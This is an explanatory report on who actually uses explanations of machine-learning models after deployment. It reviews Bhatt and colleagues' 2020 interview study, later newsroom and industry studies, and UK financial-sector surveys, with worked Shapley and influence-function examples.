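# Who uses explanations of AI models after deployment

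## What is a model explanation, and who might use one?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is any output meant to tell a person why the model behaved as it did. Banks use machine-learning models to estimate whether a borrower will default, hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses and doses, and online platforms use them to flag abusive posts. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so researchers have built separate methods to explain them. This field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Although the name is fairly recent, the need for explanations is older. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component.

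*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports from interviews that the main consumers of explanations were the engineers who build the models. Yet explanations are usually justified on the grounds that people outside the engineering team need them. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in a provision the paper cites, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Whether the usual justification holds depends on who uses explanations and for what, so "explanation" and "use" both need careful definition.

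*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an explanation, which is the information a system provides about the cause of its output, from an interpretation, which is the understanding a person gains from that information. By this definition, a system can give an explanation that helps no one understand its output. The term "interpretability" has no settled meaning. This report uses it to mean methods of understanding a model's behaviour, mostly those based on its internal computation.

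### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the model rejected a particular application. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which features it relies on across all applicants. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a full global explanation is often impossible for a complex model. Most of the methods the book covers are local.

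Feature attribution, also called feature importance, gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. The features may be columns in a table, words in a text or patches of an image. Some methods alter the input and record how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a very small change in each feature.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with $5,000 more income. Formally, given an input *x*, a model *f* and a measure of distance *d*, the method looks for the point *c* that minimises *d*(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The formula does not guarantee that a real person could get from *x* to *c*. Bhatt and colleagues note that plausible counterfactuals are hard to find.

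Some explanations identify influential training examples, which are those that would most change a prediction if they were removed or given more weight in training. Retraining the model without each example in turn is far too slow for a large dataset, so practitioners estimate the effect with influence functions, which use derivatives of the model's error.

Another family of methods examines activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many features that people can try to label, with few features active at once. Circuit tracing identifies which internal components produce a given behaviour. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches methods to audiences. It lists developers as the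 only audience for sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, and recommends counterfactuals for every audience except developers. These matches are the researchers' judgement of fit, and they did not count who uses each method.

Language models can also produce explanations without any added method. Many write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer, and a reader can take it as an account of how the model reached that answer. Chains of thought would fall under natural-language explanations, one of five types in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. They are easy to read, but a chain of thought is itself an output of the model, and its fluency is not evidence that it matches the computation behind the answer. Martens and colleagues call an explanation unfaithful when it is inconsistent with the model, as when a bank's explanation cites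 employment stability but the model doesn't use it.

Even faithful explanations are almost never unique. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) observes that the same decision has arbitrarily many counterfactuals. Somebody therefore has to choose among them. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a rejected applicant about her income, job tenure and loan size, but not that a man with the same file would have got the loan, which is an equally valid counterfactual.

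### A worked Shapley example

Shapley values are among the most prominent forms of feature attribution. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In a model explanation, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the version known as SHAP. It starts from the prediction the model would give with no features known, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

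Suppose a bank's model predicts a default risk of 0.20 with no features known, 0.50 with only the applicant's debt known, 0.30 with only income known, and 0.70 with both.

| Order | Credit to debt | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

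The two scores sum to 0.50, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

When only the applicant's debt is treated as known, the explanation method still has to supply an income, because the model needs both as inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, distinguish two ways of doing this. One averages the model's predictions over people who have the same debt as the applicant. This can give credit to a feature the model ignores because it correlates with one the model uses. The other keeps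 the applicant's debt and draws incomes from the whole population. This avoids that problem but tests the model on combinations of debt and income that may never occur. The 0.50 in the example could therefore change with the method, even for the same model and applicant.

The scores also depend on which features are included. If the example had a third column that duplicated debt, the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive would give debt, its duplicate and income about 0.17 each under the first way of filling gaps. Without the duplicate, debt scored more than twice as high as income. Adding it would make their scores equal, even though the model's predictions for real applicants would not change. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the duplicated feature is a sensitive one, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model can produce different results.

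The scores also do not show that debt causes default. A model can predict well from proxies, and *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) concludes that the size of a Shapley value need not correspond to causality. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not creditworthy?", and the 0.35 helps answer only the first question. It does not predict how far the predicted risk would fall if the applicant paid off the debt, since removing the model's knowledge of a debt is different from removing the debt. The scores do not show whether the decision was right either, because they would be 0.35 and 0.15 even if the applicant would have repaid every instalment.

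### Who might want one

For the same lending model, the possible consumers would bring quite different questions.

| Consumer | Question |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Where does the model go wrong, and what should I change? |
| Executive | Does this system live up to the principles we have announced? |
| Decision-maker, such as a loan officer | Should I follow the model's output for this applicant? |
| Affected person, such as the applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and can I contest it or do better next time? |
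| Internal auditor, employed by the developer or deployer | Does the model meet the standard we must apply before it goes live? |
| External auditor, employed by neither | Does the model meet the standard, whatever its developer says? |
| Regulator | Does the bank comply with the law, and what should we require of it? |

Here, an auditor is someone who checks a model against a standard and did not build it. The literature often uses the term more loosely. Bhatt and colleagues write of engineers who "audit" models before deployment, which under this definition is debugging or testing. They also describe audits that fit the definition in finance, where internal risk and legal teams must review every model before deployment.

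Some of these people want incompatible things. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it, while the applicants want the information that would let them do so. Roles can also be hard to assign. When a doctor recommends treatment on a model's advice, Tomsett and colleagues list both the doctor and the patient as possible decision-makers and call the point debatable. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to sorting people by role at all, because a role lumps together what a person knows and what that person needs. An activist, for example, may want to run the same test cases as an engineer. The objection is fair as a guide to design, but roles are still the natural way to group people when asking who uses explanations, since a role largely determines who receives the explanation and what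 power that person has to respond.

"End user" is the most troublesome label in this literature because papers use it for different groups. In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), clinical end use means use by clinicians, who act on a model's output. In *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), end users are the people a decision affects, such as a researcher whose grant proposal failed. In a European Central Bank paper, *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), the term covers both groups, those who "are affected by or make use of" the results. In their abstract, Bhatt and colleagues use it for people affected by the model, but in the body of the paper they use it for people who consume the model's output or base decisions on it.

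"End user" can mean either the person who uses a model to make a decision or the person the decision affects. If a bank shows Shapley scores to its loan officers but not to applicants, explanations reach its end users only in the first sense. The two groups also differ in what they know and whose interests they serve. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes decision-makers as buffers between a model and more vulnerable people, but notes that their duty to those people varies. A physician must act in the patient's interest, while someone who processes loan applications has a weaker obligation to the applicant. An explanation that satisfies the loan officer may do nothing for the applicant. The terms "decision-maker" and "affected person" distinguish the two groups.

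### Produced, looked at, acted on

"Use" is as hard to define as "user". A system may produce an explanation that nobody opens, or someone may look at it and carry on as before. An explanation may also change what someone does, as when an engineer repairs the model, a doctor overrides a dose, or an applicant appeals.

Most claims that model explanations are used show only that they are produced. A company that reports "using" explainability has typically established that its software generates explanations. A company can also supply the information a law requires whether or not anyone reads it. Researchers often assume that users will do something with explanations. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) call this a core assumption of the field in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, and find that earlier work does not clearly connect the information in an explanation to what users do.

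People who are shown an explanation may barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants then saw an AI suggestion, in most conditions with a feature-attribution explanation, and made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent under five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of readers missed it. That figure overstates how much people ignored the explanations, because the researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone already agreed with the AI. A quick look was not obviously careless, since final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over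 twenty seconds, perhaps because harder cases take longer.

We can't tell whether people looked at an explanation by asking whether they found it useful. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward and showed them dosing advice with four kinds of explanation. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with a mean of 962 fixations against 704 for safe advice, but almost all of the difference was in how much they looked at the recommendation itself. The explanations received 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference the study was too small to interpret. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each kind were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

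It is even harder to say what counts as action. Mansi and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about an imagined AI system and listed 60 actions they might take with its information, from phoning a pharmacist to trusting the system more. These are intentions stated in response to a non-interactive mock-up, and a change in trust counts as use only in a broad sense.

At least one study has observed a change in how people check AI advice. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 clinically trained people to judge chest X-rays with AI advice that was wrong in a quarter of cases. Half of them could open a card that named the region to inspect and the signs to look for. When the advice was wrong, this group moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray more often, and looked at the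 X-ray for longer, than the group without the card. But the researchers had written the advice in advance, so the card offered help in checking it without explaining any model's reasoning.

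## What did the first study of deployed explanations find?

By 2019 researchers had published many methods for explaining models, but there was little evidence of what organisations did with them. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people in organisations to find out, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so. When presenting the work, they said they had interviewed 50 people in 30 organisations. The interviewees fell into two groups, which answered different questions.

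Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation tools, led interviews with one group of about twenty data scientists whose teams did not use such tools. It asked how they built models, what gave them trouble, and whether explanations would help. Most struggled with debugging and wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. Some wanted a warning when the data reaching a live model drifted from its training data. Others wanted reasons they could give to customers, and those in finance wanted help with the internal reviews that bank rules require. The data scientists were describing what they hoped for, not what they already did, but their answers show that they thought explanations could be useful to other people as well as themselves.

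The main result comes from the other group, about thirty people at about twenty organisations who had experience with explanation methods. In interviews lasting thirty minutes to two hours, Bhatt and colleagues asked what types of explanation they had used, who the audience was, and whether the purpose was to develop the model, inform decision-makers or tell end users how the organisation had acted on the model's output. Bhatt and colleagues report that engineers were the most common users of explanations, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The most common technique was feature attribution, usually with Shapley values. Engineers used it mainly to check whether what a model had learned made sense.

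The study focused on local explanations. In their slides, Bhatt and colleagues define explainability as insight into a model's behaviour "for specific datapoint(s)". The study largely did not cover global explanations, which an auditor or regulator might well prefer.

### Eight uses

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the result with eight deployed uses.

| Field | What the model did | Technique | Consumer | How the organisation judged the explanation |
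|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicted loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance | Assessed risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Content moderation | Flagged malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Finance | Guided cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Facial recognition | Detected smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
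| Healthcare | Assessed Medicare applications | Counterfactuals | Engineers | Size of the change |
| Content moderation | Judged the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of the change |
| Content moderation | Detected adult and violent images | Adversarial perturbation | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of the change |

Five of the eight served engineers and three served other professionals. None served an affected person.

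The last column lists mathematical properties of the explanation. Completeness means that the feature scores add up to the prediction. Sensitivity is how much the scores move when the input changes slightly, and faithfulness is whether they match the effect of altering the features. None of these measures whether a loan officer understood the explanation or made better decisions with it.

Not all five engineering uses clearly involve explanations. At an organisation that Bhatt and colleagues call D, a research team built models to detect adult and violent images, and a quality-assurance team searched for the smallest change to an image that would get it past the model. The team's engineers then saw the average size of that change over a set of test images. A larger average means the model is harder to fool, so they can use it to choose between two versions, but they can't learn from it why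 the model flagged a particular picture. Bhatt and colleagues concede that the purpose is less transparency than "protecting the integrity of the algorithmic decision-making process".

Organisation E did something similar with text, but used feature attribution to decide which words to change first. For each word *x*ᵢ in a post, its engineers computed ∂*f*ᵧ/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the model's confidence in its chosen label *y* changes with that word. They then altered words, starting with the highest-scoring, until the label changed.

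Bhatt and colleagues' conference poster leaves out the uses at organisations D and E. Of the remaining six uses, three were for engineers and three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Engineers lead in the longer table only because it includes the two omitted uses, both of which were robustness testing.

### Four attempts to explain

Organisation A supplies explanations to financial institutions that use models to assess credit risk. Before a model goes live, the institution's risk analysts review its Shapley values to see whether it relies on the features a human would use. Loan officers also have access to the explanations. But Bhatt and colleagues describe officers examining the model's output and deciding whether to override it before organisation A generates the explanation. If that order holds in daily use, the explanation comes too late to affect the officer's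 decision, though the officer might still learn something about the model.

It is less clear whether applicants received explanations. Customer-support staff could use the Shapley values to answer people who asked about a decision, with statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". But Bhatt and colleagues also write that end users did not see these explanations, and that organisation A hoped to show them eventually. Perhaps staff could pass on explanations but seldom did.

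The percentages would also have hidden how much each feature changed the prediction. They give each feature's share of the total, ignoring sign, so a feature with Shapley value φᵢ gets |φᵢ| / Σⱼ|φⱼ|. In the earlier lending example, debt had a value of 0.35 and income 0.15, which makes 70% and 30%. Values of 0.035 and 0.015 would give the same percentages, though the two features would have hardly moved the prediction. An applicant told that debt was 70% of the decision doesn't learn how much it raised the predicted risk.

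Organisation B tries to detect drivers' facial expressions in video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which are feature attributions that colour the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. For a smile, they expected the heatmap to highlight the mouth. On very small datasets, the heatmaps helped them work out why the model detected smiles that weren't there. The engineers also found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

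The engineers could not extend this to 100 million frames. With tabular data, an engineer can average the scores for debt over all applicants, because the debt column always holds debt. But a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, so its average score means nothing. The engineers discussed grouping similar heatmaps, but people would still have had to label each group. They partly solved the problem by building models that needed less explaining. Separate networks detect closed eyes, yawns and other signs, and a simple model combines them into a judgement of drowsiness, so an engineer can see which sign mattered. Organisation B did not show heatmaps to drivers, who would probably have had little use for them.

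Organisation C had a much better reason to explain its model to the people affected. It wanted to find errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and to tell applicants how to correct them. Counterfactuals suit that purpose well, but the documented users are engineers. They compared models by the distance between an application and its counterfactual, since a model is fragile if a tiny change in the input changes its decision. The original search method was slow, and organisation C had to speed it up. The search could also propose infeasible changes and was not guaranteed to find the best counterfactual.

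The firm CognitiveScale built a commercial product, Cortex Certifai, on the same counterfactual method. *Certifai* (2020), by Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, describes the product's intended user as a model developer, who can then share the results with risk officers or people affected by the model's decisions. Affected people therefore see an explanation only if the developer shares it.

Organisation F wanted to show drivers how it had priced their insurance by identifying the past drivers who had most influenced the prediction. It used influence functions, which score a training example *z* for a new case *x* as follows:

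*I*(*z*, *x*) = −∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so the exact calculation is impractical and even approximations can be slow. Organisation F found the calculation too slow to give drivers an answer.

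When the insurer let the calculation run anyway, the results were not very useful, because many of the influential drivers were outliers and the same ones came up for every customer. This is probably because a model often fits an unusual driver badly, which can make ∇*L*(*z*) large, and that term in the formula is the same whoever the new customer is. A customer who wanted to know how the insurer priced people like her would have seen records of unusual drivers instead. Over half the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential training examples, but only one had deployed them.

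### Why explanations stayed inside

Many organisations judged explanations by whether they matched the judgement of domain experts, and often they didn't. Organisation A, for instance, preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations clashed with human intuition. It had some reason to distrust LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input. Other researchers had traced the method's instability partly to this random sampling. But an explanation can surprise an expert either because it is wrong about the model or because the model is doing something odd. An organisation that picks whichever method agrees with its experts will miss some of the cases where the model is at fault.

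Bhatt and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data with no causal basis. An engineer who learns that the cheek detector is looking at the mouth has found something to fix, while an applicant who learns that a bank's model relied on a meaningless correlation has grounds for a complaint. Bhatt and colleagues present spurious correlations as a limitation of the explanation techniques. This is true when the explanation misrepresents the model. When the explanation is accurate, the limitation is in the model, and keeping the explanation within the organisation protects the organisation more than the applicant.

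Many organisations also thought that explanations did not reach end users because they lacked a causal interpretation. One chief scientist called finding causal factors "the holy grail of explainability". The lack of a causal interpretation is a serious obstacle to advising people how to get a different result in future, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a bank used wrong information about her.

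Slow computation clearly stopped organisation F, but it is a weaker reason in general because many explanations don't have to be immediate. For example, a bank that takes a day to send a refusal could compute the reasons overnight.

Bhatt and colleagues also cite privacy as a reason. Someone who requested many counterfactuals could work out where the model switches from refusal to acceptance and so copy it, and an explanation based on influential examples may expose other customers' data. They suggest adding random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero to explanations before release. That would make some counterfactuals wrong. A search for the smallest sufficient rise in income stops just past the point where the decision changes, so noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative would give the applicant too low a figure about half the time.

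Privacy concerns may not have held organisations back much in 2019. Bhatt and colleagues list privacy among the obstacles to showing explanations to end users, but they also write that interviewees did not explicitly mention it as something they wanted from explanations. On their poster, they report that few organisations raised privacy concerns.

The last reason is that organisations often had no clear idea what they wanted explanations for. Some executives wanted them because the organisation's AI principles called for them. Bhatt and colleagues recommend that an organisation first decide who will use an explanation, then ask those people what they need and whether an explanation would help. They also recommend deciding what happens next, in particular whether those people will only read the explanation or can also give feedback that changes the model.

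A workshop held after the study suggests that some engineers were getting little out of explanations, even though engineers may have been their main users. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a day of discussion among 33 participants, including 15 machine-learning developers, 9 policymakers, 6 legal experts and 3 designers. One participant said that data scientists knew about explanation methods but were "clueless about how to use" them. Another, from a financial institution, said data scientists would consider the subject only when they had to or when they expected somebody to raise it. A third described language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris, in an organisation that had no procedure for a data scientist to expose and correct such errors.

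### How well the evidence supports the finding

Bhatt and colleagues write in their abstract that "the majority of deployments" are for engineers rather than affected end users, but they give no count of deployments to support this. The eight uses are a selection, and apparently not a representative one. They say in their slides that most use cases were in finance or healthcare, but only three of the eight are, or four counting insurance. The eight may not be independent either, since the account of organisation A mentions loans, cash distribution and malicious reviews, which correspond to three of them.

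It is also unclear what would count as one deployment. Engineers may well be in the majority if each organisation or model counts as one, but if each explanation that somebody sees counts, a single moderation system that highlights suspicious words all day could count for more than every engineering team in the study. Later researchers did count answers. *Position*, a 2026 paper on explainability research, includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 52.9% of whom named debugging as a goal of their explanations.

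The wording of the claim has varied a good deal. The slides by Bhatt and colleagues describe the consumers as "almost exclusively ML engineers", which the table contradicts. After the workshop, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues wrote that explainable machine learning was not serving transparency for external stakeholders at all. Bhatt's doctoral thesis (2023) more carefully describes "limited adoption" for the benefit of those stakeholders. The broad version is still repeated. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites the study for the claim that engineers primarily use these tools for debugging and model development "across domains".

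Most of the organisations in the main group belonged to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI and employed three of the study's authors. It had 100 member organisations at the time, including companies, universities and civil society groups, according to its *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019). Organisations that join such a body probably care more about transparency than most, so since they weren't providing explanations to affected people, others probably weren't either. The sample is weaker evidence about the share of explanations that went to engineers, because organisations with large research teams may have unusually many engineers interested in explanation methods.

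Some of the authors had a commercial interest in the subject. Ankur Taly worked for Fiddler Labs and Joydeep Ghosh for CognitiveScale, both of which sold explanation tools. Ruchir Puri worked for IBM, which had released a free collection of such tools in August 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Fiddler raises $10.2 million for AI that explains its reasoning*. This interest is most troubling for the interviews with data scientists who did not yet use explanations. Fiddler asked them whether explanations would solve their problems, and when it announced its funding, it said that many enterprises were holding back from AI for lack of explainability. The finding about affected people is less suspect because it does little to promote existing tools, although it suggests a market for better ones.

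The interviewees also reported on themselves and their coworkers. Bhatt and colleagues did not observe anyone using an explanation, so an engineer who glanced at a heatmap once might count the same as one who relied on it every week. Someone who develops models knows what the development team does with explanations, but may not know what customer support tells applicants or what the legal department sends to a regulator. When Bhatt and colleagues asked who the audience was, they gave research scientists, product managers, domain experts and users as examples. Leaving out auditors and regulators may have made interviewees less likely to think of them.

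Another difficulty is that engineers mostly used explanations before launch. At organisation D, for example, engineers used them to compare candidate models and versions of the same model. Loan officers and content moderators, by contrast, work with a model that is already running. If we counted only explanations used after launch, the engineers' lead would shrink and might disappear.

Some of the work before launch also went beyond debugging. Organisation D's quality-assurance team tested models built by a separate research team, and risk analysts at organisation A's clients reviewed models trained by data scientists. These reviewers are internal auditors if they have a standard to apply. If organisation E divides the work as D does, the engineers who build models account for only three of the eight uses, and colleagues who check those models account for another three.

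## Does the finding still hold?

Bhatt and colleagues claimed that engineers are the main users of explanations and that people affected by a model seldom receive them. Later studies mostly support the claim about affected people. They cast doubt on the claim about engineers, because some engineering teams apparently use no explanation methods, and others want explanations mainly to satisfy people outside the team.

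### Newsrooms

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, published in September 2026, comes closest to repeating the original interviews. It studies news recommenders, the models that choose which articles a reader sees. The researchers took some of their questions from Bhatt and colleagues and interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *LA Times*. No interviewee said that their organisation used explanation or interpretability algorithms for any purpose.

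When a recommender produced a strange result, engineers still had to work out why, mostly by hand. One described picking a few users and checking what the model gave them. Another looked at a user's past behavior and that of the most similar users. Several examined article embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each article's text, to see which articles the model treated as alike. Finding that a reader got an article because similar readers had opened it is arguably an explanation, even without explanation software, and researchers who ask only about named methods will miss this kind of work.

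Three of the organisations had internal dashboards for editors. These mostly showed what the recommender did, such as how diverse its suggestions were, and didn't explain why, but they were still useful. One data scientist praised such tools for exposing bad pairings and recalled a recommender that linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors could see the problem without feature scores, and they objected.

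At one organisation, though, editors also saw what a product manager called "feature significance", and staff would look up an article's features when an editor wondered why it had done worse than expected. This is the clearest use of an explanation in the study, and it served editors. The paper also cites Martin Spišák and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to interpret article embeddings for editors at *The Telegraph*. Dhar and colleagues had listed developers as the only audience for that method.

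The researchers conclude that explanation tools mainly support internal debugging, and say this echoes Bhatt and colleagues. Their interviews don't really support that conclusion, because if no organisation said it used such tools, the interviews can't show what the tools are mainly for. They also don't establish that engineers never use them. When asked about feature attribution for debugging, the product manager who mentioned feature significance guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". With fewer than two interviews per organisation, a good deal could have gone unmentioned.

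The evidence about readers is more consistent. Seven of the nine organisations personalised their recommendations, but only one interviewee described explanations already shown to readers, and those were generic labels, such as a note that a suggestion was based on the reader's area. One data scientist's team discussed explanations about twice a year and remained unconvinced that readers wanted them. A product manager worried that explanations would provoke complaints from people who had so far been content. An engineer recalled only one enquiry in the recommender's first year, from a student interested in the subject.

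Receiving only one enquiry is weak evidence that readers don't care, because readers who don't know that a model chose the articles, or whom to ask about it, won't write in. Practitioners may underestimate the demand. In a survey by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, a representative sample of the US public gave transparency a higher priority than AI practitioners did. But saying in a survey that transparency matters takes no effort, so the answers may overstate demand.

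The newsroom interviews therefore confirm that explanations seldom reach affected people, but they provide no evidence that engineers are heavy users. Both results may apply only to news. A newspaper has less reason than a bank to explain its model to anyone, because a reader can ignore a poor recommendation more easily than an applicant can ignore being refused a loan.

### Signs of wider adoption

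Explanation methods seem to have become more common across industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of people who develop or manage AI in companies. In studies from before 2022, practitioners typically improvised ways of explaining models, without guidance or support, and many had never heard of the free toolkits researchers offered. In studies since 2023, they more often describe explanation as a routine task with formal requirements, and more of them use toolkits such as IBM's AIX360.

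Practitioners have also begun customising SHAP and LIME to show the features and outputs most relevant to their stakeholders, according to interviews by Umm-e Habiba and others that Deng and colleagues cite. An engineer debugging a model would have little reason to do this, so the explanations were presumably for someone else. But a stakeholder can be a manager, a client or a compliance officer as easily as a rejected applicant. Deng and colleagues also report that technical staff often lack the training to present SHAP or LIME results to designers, business managers and compliance staff. More people within companies may therefore be receiving explanations that are no easier to follow than before.

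This qualifies the 2020 result, though the evidence for a trend is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of the studies being compared involved different people in different companies, questioned by different researchers. One exception is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, but it concerned attitudes to AI ethics in general. The review also left out studies that involved only end users or public-sector developers. It can show that practitioners produce more explanations than they used to, but it can't show much about whether affected people read them.

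The interviews that fit the 2020 result least well concern models that process text. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people in industry and five university researchers between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). They asked why each person used explanations and sorted the answers by purpose. Nine of the ten industry participants gave reasons that the researchers classed as justifying the model's output, a category that covers earning users' trust, satisfying stakeholders and complying with regulations. The table of motives lists only four of the ten as wanting to debug a model.

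This is probably less of a reversal of what Bhatt and colleagues found than it looks. In their text, Dhaini and colleagues attribute debugging to three more industry participants whom the table lists only under justification, which would bring the debugging total to seven. The justification category is also broad enough to include a data scientist who wanted to extract knowledge from a model, which has little to do with persuading anybody.

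The reason for generating explanations doesn't determine who reads them. An engineer may generate explanations so that users will trust a model, yet those users may never see one. One consultant wanted explanations in order "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations" and reassure clients who were afraid of black-box models. Such a client might look at some explanations before agreeing to the purchase and never again. The explanations would have served the consultant's purpose, but the patients or customers whom the model later assessed would not have benefited from them directly.

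Seven of the 15 participants said explanation had been a main requirement in their projects, five called it an additional feature, and three said their projects had not considered it. Eleven said current methods were insufficient for their goals. The participants had reason to be enthusiastic, since the researchers had recruited only people with experience of explanation or interpretability.

Even where explanations are required, engineers may not agree on what that requirement means. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at the German manufacturer Daimler Truck to think aloud as they wrote explanation requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants gathered possible requirements through interviews, brainstorming or task analysis, then wrote them down formally and checked the result.

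The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. Especially in brainstorming, they tended to turn to familiar properties such as performance and safety, which are easier to measure. The vagueness carried over into the later stages. When checking the requirements, participants often discussed the wording and neglected whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system or make a decision. Habiba and colleagues call the results preliminary, and an exercise with eight people at one company is not evidence of who uses explanations in deployed trucks. The results do fit the earlier finding that organisations often had no clear idea what they wanted explanations for, and suggest the problem has persisted even though tools are no longer scarce.

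### Firms that report an explanation method

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, reports much higher use of explanations. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% were using AI, and 81% of those (about 72 firms) used some explanation method. Feature importance was the most popular method, at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%, and over half of firms used three or more methods.

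These figures leave little doubt that explanation methods are common in UK finance. They don't contradict Bhatt and colleagues, who found many of their own examples in finance, because the published results on explanation methods don't show who reads the explanations. A bank would count towards the 81% whether its data scientists computed Shapley values before launch and then deleted them, its loan officers saw the values beside each application, or it used them to write refusal letters to applicants.

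The figure also doesn't show how many models a firm explains. Large UK banks had a median of 39 uses of AI each and large international banks had 49, but a bank that explained only one of them would still count as a user of explanations. The survey asked who was accountable for AI, and among firms using or planning to use it, 72% named executive leadership and 64% named developers and data science teams. But an executive can be accountable for a model without looking at explanations of it.

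Although firms widely used explanation methods, only 34% of those using or planning to use AI said they completely understood the technologies they used, while 46% said they partly understood them. The Bank of England attributes the gaps in understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses and 65% of those in human resources. Firms may therefore have the least insight into the models that assess their staff and job applicants.

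The Bank and the FCA have since run a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Press coverage suggests that dependence on suppliers has grown. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third-party AI was in 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. The 2024 figures imply that about a third of such systems came from outside suppliers, since those systems were as likely as others to be rated highly material. The two surveys may have defined third-party AI differently, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

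In a 2026 survey, only 24% of respondents said they knew third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. A supplier's assurance that a model is safe does not explain the model.

### Products built on another company's language model

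The engineers in the 2020 study mostly worked on models that their own organisations had built. Many product teams now use a language model that another company trained and runs. They reach it through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. They can change what they send, but they can't see the model's weights or activations.

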